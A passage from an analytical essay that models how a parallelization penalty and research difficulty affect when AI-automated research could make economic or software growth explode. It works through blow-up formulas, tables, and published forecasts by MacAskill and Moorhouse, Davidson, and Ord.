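Trammell's paper also proposes studying the history of improvements to NanoGPT. If two improvements work independently, different researchers could have found them at the same time. If one is useful only after the other, researchers probably had to find them in sequence. The available examples include both kinds. In a similar project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 whose gains added up. In the NanoGPT competition, by contrast, many later records built on a November 2024 change to the model's architecture.

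For the economic threshold, either test would also need a comparison with human teams of different sizes working toward the same goal. The NanoGPT records come from people who joined when they liked and could read all earlier solutions, so they measure how fast the field advanced but not how much faster a larger team would have been.

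## How the penalty changes the timing on either side of the threshold

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on whether the loop gain G is above or below one, but over the next few decades, G's distance from one can matter more. An economy barely above the threshold may take centuries to explode, while one well below it can make a century of progress in ten years. The parallelization exponent λ affects the timing in both cases, even when changing it does not move the threshold.

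### The time to blow-up

Suppose technology grows at a rate g that is proportional to A^ε. When A rises by 1%, g rises by ε%. Since A itself grows at the rate g, g increases by εg² a year. The reciprocal, 1/g, then falls by exactly ε each year. When it reaches zero, growth is infinite, so

time to blow-up = 1/(ε × initial growth rate)

If growth starts at 3% a year, it becomes infinite after 333 years if ε is 0.1, 67 years if ε is 0.5, and 33 years if ε is 1. In each case, growth reaches 30% a year after nine tenths of that time.

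The exponent ε equals β(G − 1), so the speed depends on β as well as the loop gain G. Halving both λ and β leaves r and G unchanged but halves ε, which doubles the wait. A heavier penalty also reduces the initial growth rate, because the extra researchers that automation provides achieve less.

Suppose AI software has been improving by 50% a year when automation raises research effort tenfold. The stock of chips is fixed, so G is simply r, which is 1.25 in every row:

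| λ | β | ε | Growth right after automation | Years to blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 500% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 158% | 6.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 89% | 22 |

All three cases are consistent with the same steady growth in the past. Growth explodes in all three, but the time until it does ranges from one year to more than twenty.

Tadepalli derives the same exponent for his model, in which r is the smaller of the efficiency ratio and the capability ratio. He also expresses the result in terms of cumulative research, meaning all research so far, net of duplication. Each 1% increase in cumulative research eventually raises the growth rate by r − 1 percent. At his central estimate of 1.07, cumulative research has to increase about 20,000-fold for the growth rate to double. At r = 1.4, a sixfold increase is enough.

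If the loop took over at today's pace of software progress, his central estimate would put the blow-up about 16 years away at λ = 1 and 33 at λ = 0.5. His simulation produces an explosion 49% of the time, so that percentage alone doesn't determine when one would happen.

### Just above and just below the threshold

With a growing population, economies on opposite sides of the threshold can look similar for a long time. If machines do all the research and capital keeps pace with output, research effort grows at g/(1−α) + n. Multiplying this by λ and subtracting βg for rising difficulty gives the rate at which g itself changes:

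growth rate of g = λn + εg

The term λn is the same on both sides of the threshold. The two sides differ only in the sign of ε, which has little effect while εg is small.

Take λ = 1, β = 3, population growth of 1% a year and technology growth that starts at 2%. The threshold is a capital share of two thirds, and output per person grows as follows:

| Year | Capital share 0.66 | Capital share 0.67 |
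|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9% | 6.1% |
| 50 | 9.0% | 10% |
| 100 | 13% | 18% |
| 200 | 25% | 73% |
| Long run | settles at 50% | infinite after 286 years |

The economy below the threshold eventually grows far faster than Davidson's 30% a year, although it never explodes. For the first century, an observer would have trouble telling it apart from the economy above the threshold. Halving λ and β together doubles all these times, so the figures for year 50 would apply in year 100.

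These paths depend on two centuries of population growth. If population stayed constant, the economy with a capital share of 0.67 would take about 1,650 years to blow up, and growth in the other economy would slowly fade.

Far above the threshold, the wait is much shorter. With a capital share of 0.9, a constant population and r = 1/3, the formula gives 7 years for λ = 1 and 29 years for λ = 0.25. These are minimum times, because capital lags behind output when growth speeds up.

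### A sudden increase in researchers

A large enough increase in research effort produces very fast growth even without a feedback loop. If effort rises a thousandfold, progress is at first 178 times as fast at λ = 0.75, 32 times as fast at λ = 0.5 and 8 times as fast at λ = 0.3. The speedup then shrinks as further progress becomes more difficult.

Suppose technology was growing by 1% a year and research effort by 3%, so r is one third. Effort jumps a thousandfold once, then goes back to growing by 3% a year. The growth rate of technology is:

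| λ | β | At first | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 178% | 36% | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 32% | 22% | 6.0% | 1.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 7.9% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 2.3% |

At λ = 0.75, technology roughly doubles in the first year. This makes each further percentage gain almost five times as hard, so growth falls quickly. At λ = 0.3, the surge is weaker but fades so slowly that growth after 50 years is the highest of the three. Technology eventually reaches ten times the level it would have had without the jump, whatever the value of λ.

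The first decade brings as much progress as 170 years at the old rate if λ is 0.75, 120 years if it is 0.5 and 62 years if it is 0.3. People living through that decade would probably care more about how much progress it brought than about whether the economy was heading towards infinity.

The highest growth rates in the table also require the new researchers to start work all at once. At λ = 0.75, growth halves within about three months, so a company that took several years to build its data centers would never reach 178% growth. At λ = 0.3, growth takes about 17 years to halve, so a delay of a few years changes the peak little.

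### The penalty in published forecasts

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask what it would take to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. They use λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. They don't count the penalty twice, because 2.4 is the β that the published version of Bloom and colleagues' study gives for that λ.

For progress to become ten times as fast immediately, effort has to jump 21.5-fold. It then has to grow by 40% a year, rather than the usual 4%, to keep up with rising difficulty. Over the decade, effort increases 620-fold in total. If effort grows smoothly instead, it has to double about every year.

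In their conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold a year for a decade after AI matches human researchers, a ten-millionfold increase in total. They calculate that this would bring more than 300 years of progress. An exact solution of their equation with the same inputs gives about 280 years.

The conclusion is also fairly robust to the penalty. If λ and β change together so that r stays the same, the same growth in effort gives 220 years of progress at λ = 0.5, 120 at λ = 0.3 and 86 at λ = 0.25. These figures take the growth in AI research effort as given, but part of that growth comes from better algorithms, which a heavier penalty could also slow down.

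The form of the penalty matters more. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in a footnote that credits Trammell, consider an alternative in which the growth rate depends on the logarithm of research effort. They choose its constants so that a small increase in effort today has the same effect as at λ = 0.75. A ten-millionfold increase in effort then raises technology growth 13-fold, from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. With a constant λ of 0.75, it would initially raise growth about 178,000-fold. The alternative leaves out rising difficulty, and they concede that adding it back would make a century of technological progress in a decade uncertain.

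They also recognize that many experiments take time and need equipment, but respond that fields such as mathematics and computational biology could advance enough to raise the average, and that abundant AI labor could design much better experiments. This is plausible for some fields, but it is a judgement about how research works that the calculation doesn't test.

An earlier simulation, published by Davidson in 2023, forecast how quickly AI would go from doing 20% of economic tasks to doing all of them. Its default λ was 0.7. One reviewer wanted a much lower λ, meaning a heavier penalty, and cited Besiroglu's estimates of 0.02 to 0.13 for machine learning research. Lowering λ to 0.1 delayed full automation by five years, from 2040 to 2045, under the default settings, but by only about two years under settings that assumed faster progress. The effect was probably small because much of the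 progress in the simulation came from spending on larger training runs, which doesn't require new discoveries.

Davidson replied that rising salaries make the penalty look larger than it is, and that he had already accounted for this by basing his investment growth rates on how fast the research community could expand. He also expected AI researchers to face a lower penalty than human researchers.

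His most interesting reply was that a heavy penalty makes AI more valuable in one respect. Fast researchers can replace numerous ones, and speed carries no parallelization penalty. Suppose a company has enough computing power for a thousand AI researchers at human speed, or for ten that work a hundred times as fast:

| λ | 1,000 researchers at human speed | 10 researchers at 100 times human speed |
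|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.75 | 178 | 562 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 200 |

The figures show the pace of research relative to one person. At λ = 0.3, the small, fast team progresses 25 times as fast as the large one. The advantage shrinks if experiments take as long as before, and hardware limits how fast a single copy can run. Still, forecasts that treat all extra computing power as extra researchers can overstate the delay from a heavy penalty.

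The same distinction matters for AI tools that help people. If an assistant doubles the speed of every part of a researcher's work, progress should double. If a model instead counts the speedup as twice as many researchers, progress in the model would rise by only 7% at λ = 0.1.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) includes the penalty as one of several uncertain parameters. The others are the initial speed-up when AI takes over AI research, the returns to research (r), and the distance to the physical limits of software. Davidson and Houlden hold computing power constant and run many simulations with different parameter values. At least three years of AI progress fit into one year in about 60% of runs, and at least ten years do in about 20%. Because they attribute half of recent progress to software, three years of total progress means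 six years of software progress.

For a given r, a lower λ reduces the change in pace on both sides of the threshold. The research equation implies that each doubling of software efficiency multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(λ(1−1/r)). After software improves about a thousandfold, the pace relative to its starting value is:

| r | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

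A heavy penalty therefore slows an explosion, but it also makes a fizzle last longer. The size of the initial speed-up can then matter more than which side of the threshold growth is on. For example, a tenfold speed-up that slows to 41% of its starting pace is still faster than a twofold speed-up that accelerates 1.8-fold.

In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues that reaches infinite output within six years, a lower λ would likewise delay the explosion without preventing it, as long as β fell in proportion in every research sector.

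### Physical limits

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI capabilities to become infinite. He interprets the date of a singularity to mean that something missing from the equation must take over before then. AI could reach the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data long before it reached the limits of intelligence. Energy is limited too, since the solar system has only one star and expansion beyond it would be slow.

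These limits rule out the infinity but not necessarily the acceleration that leads up to it. How much acceleration is possible depends on ε and on how far technology can improve. If technology can improve M-fold, growth can rise by a factor of at most M^ε before it hits the ceiling. With M = 100 and initial growth of 3%:

| ε | Years to blow-up without a limit | Years until technology has improved 100-fold | Growth rate at that point |
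|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 154 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 333 | 123 | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 67 | 60 | 30% |
| 1 | 33 | 33 | 300% |

At ε = 0.1, the economy is on a path to infinity but reaches the ceiling before growth gets to 5% a year, only 31 years earlier than an economy growing at a steady 3%. At ε = 1, the ceiling hardly changes the date, because most of the technological gains come in the last few years. Growth would peak below these figures if progress slowed gradually on the way to the limit, as Ord expects.

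Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who invoke physical limits rarely put numbers on them. Like Davidson, they set the threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year, but they measure growth from the previous peak in world output so that a recovery from a disaster doesn't count. If technology and output both start at 3% growth and keep growing at the same rate as each other, growth has to rise tenfold to reach 30%, so technology needs room to improve by a factor of 10^(1/ε). That factor is 10 at ε = 1, 100 at ε = 0.5 and 10 billion at ε = 0.1. Halving both λ and β squares it.

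AI software appears to have a lot of room to improve. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate very roughly that language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does, and they think algorithms could become much more efficient than the brain. In the earlier software example with r = 1.25, a 100,000-fold improvement would speed up progress tenfold at λ = 1, 3.2-fold at λ = 0.5 and 1.8-fold at λ = 0.25. These speedups come on top of the initial jump from automation. Davidson calls his estimates of the limits especially speculative, and higher limits would allow a more dramatic explosion.

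Limits also make it hard to tell from early data what kind of growth is under way. If an AI measure grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, it is clearly accelerating. But Ord shows that if this pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would be finite at every date. To find when growth becomes infinite, one has to add up the time that every step of improvement takes, all the way up:

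time to blow-up = ∫ dA/f(A), from today's A to infinity

Here f(A) is the yearly addition to A. If f(A) is proportional to A^(1+ε), the sum is finite for any positive ε and gives the formula above. If f(A) is A · log A, growth still accelerates without limit, but the sum is infinite and there is no singularity. Data from a limited range of A cannot show which case applies, because progress could later slow enough to cancel an early acceleration or speed up enough to make up for a weak start.

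Forecasting rapid progress requires much weaker assumptions than forecasting a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never increased, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

Some measures could become infinite without breaking a physical limit. If an AI system stopped making mistakes on a certain kind of task, its average time between failures would be infinite, although its reliability would only have risen to 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon could behave similarly. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's benchmark, but the system might still lack creativity or learn slowly from new experience.
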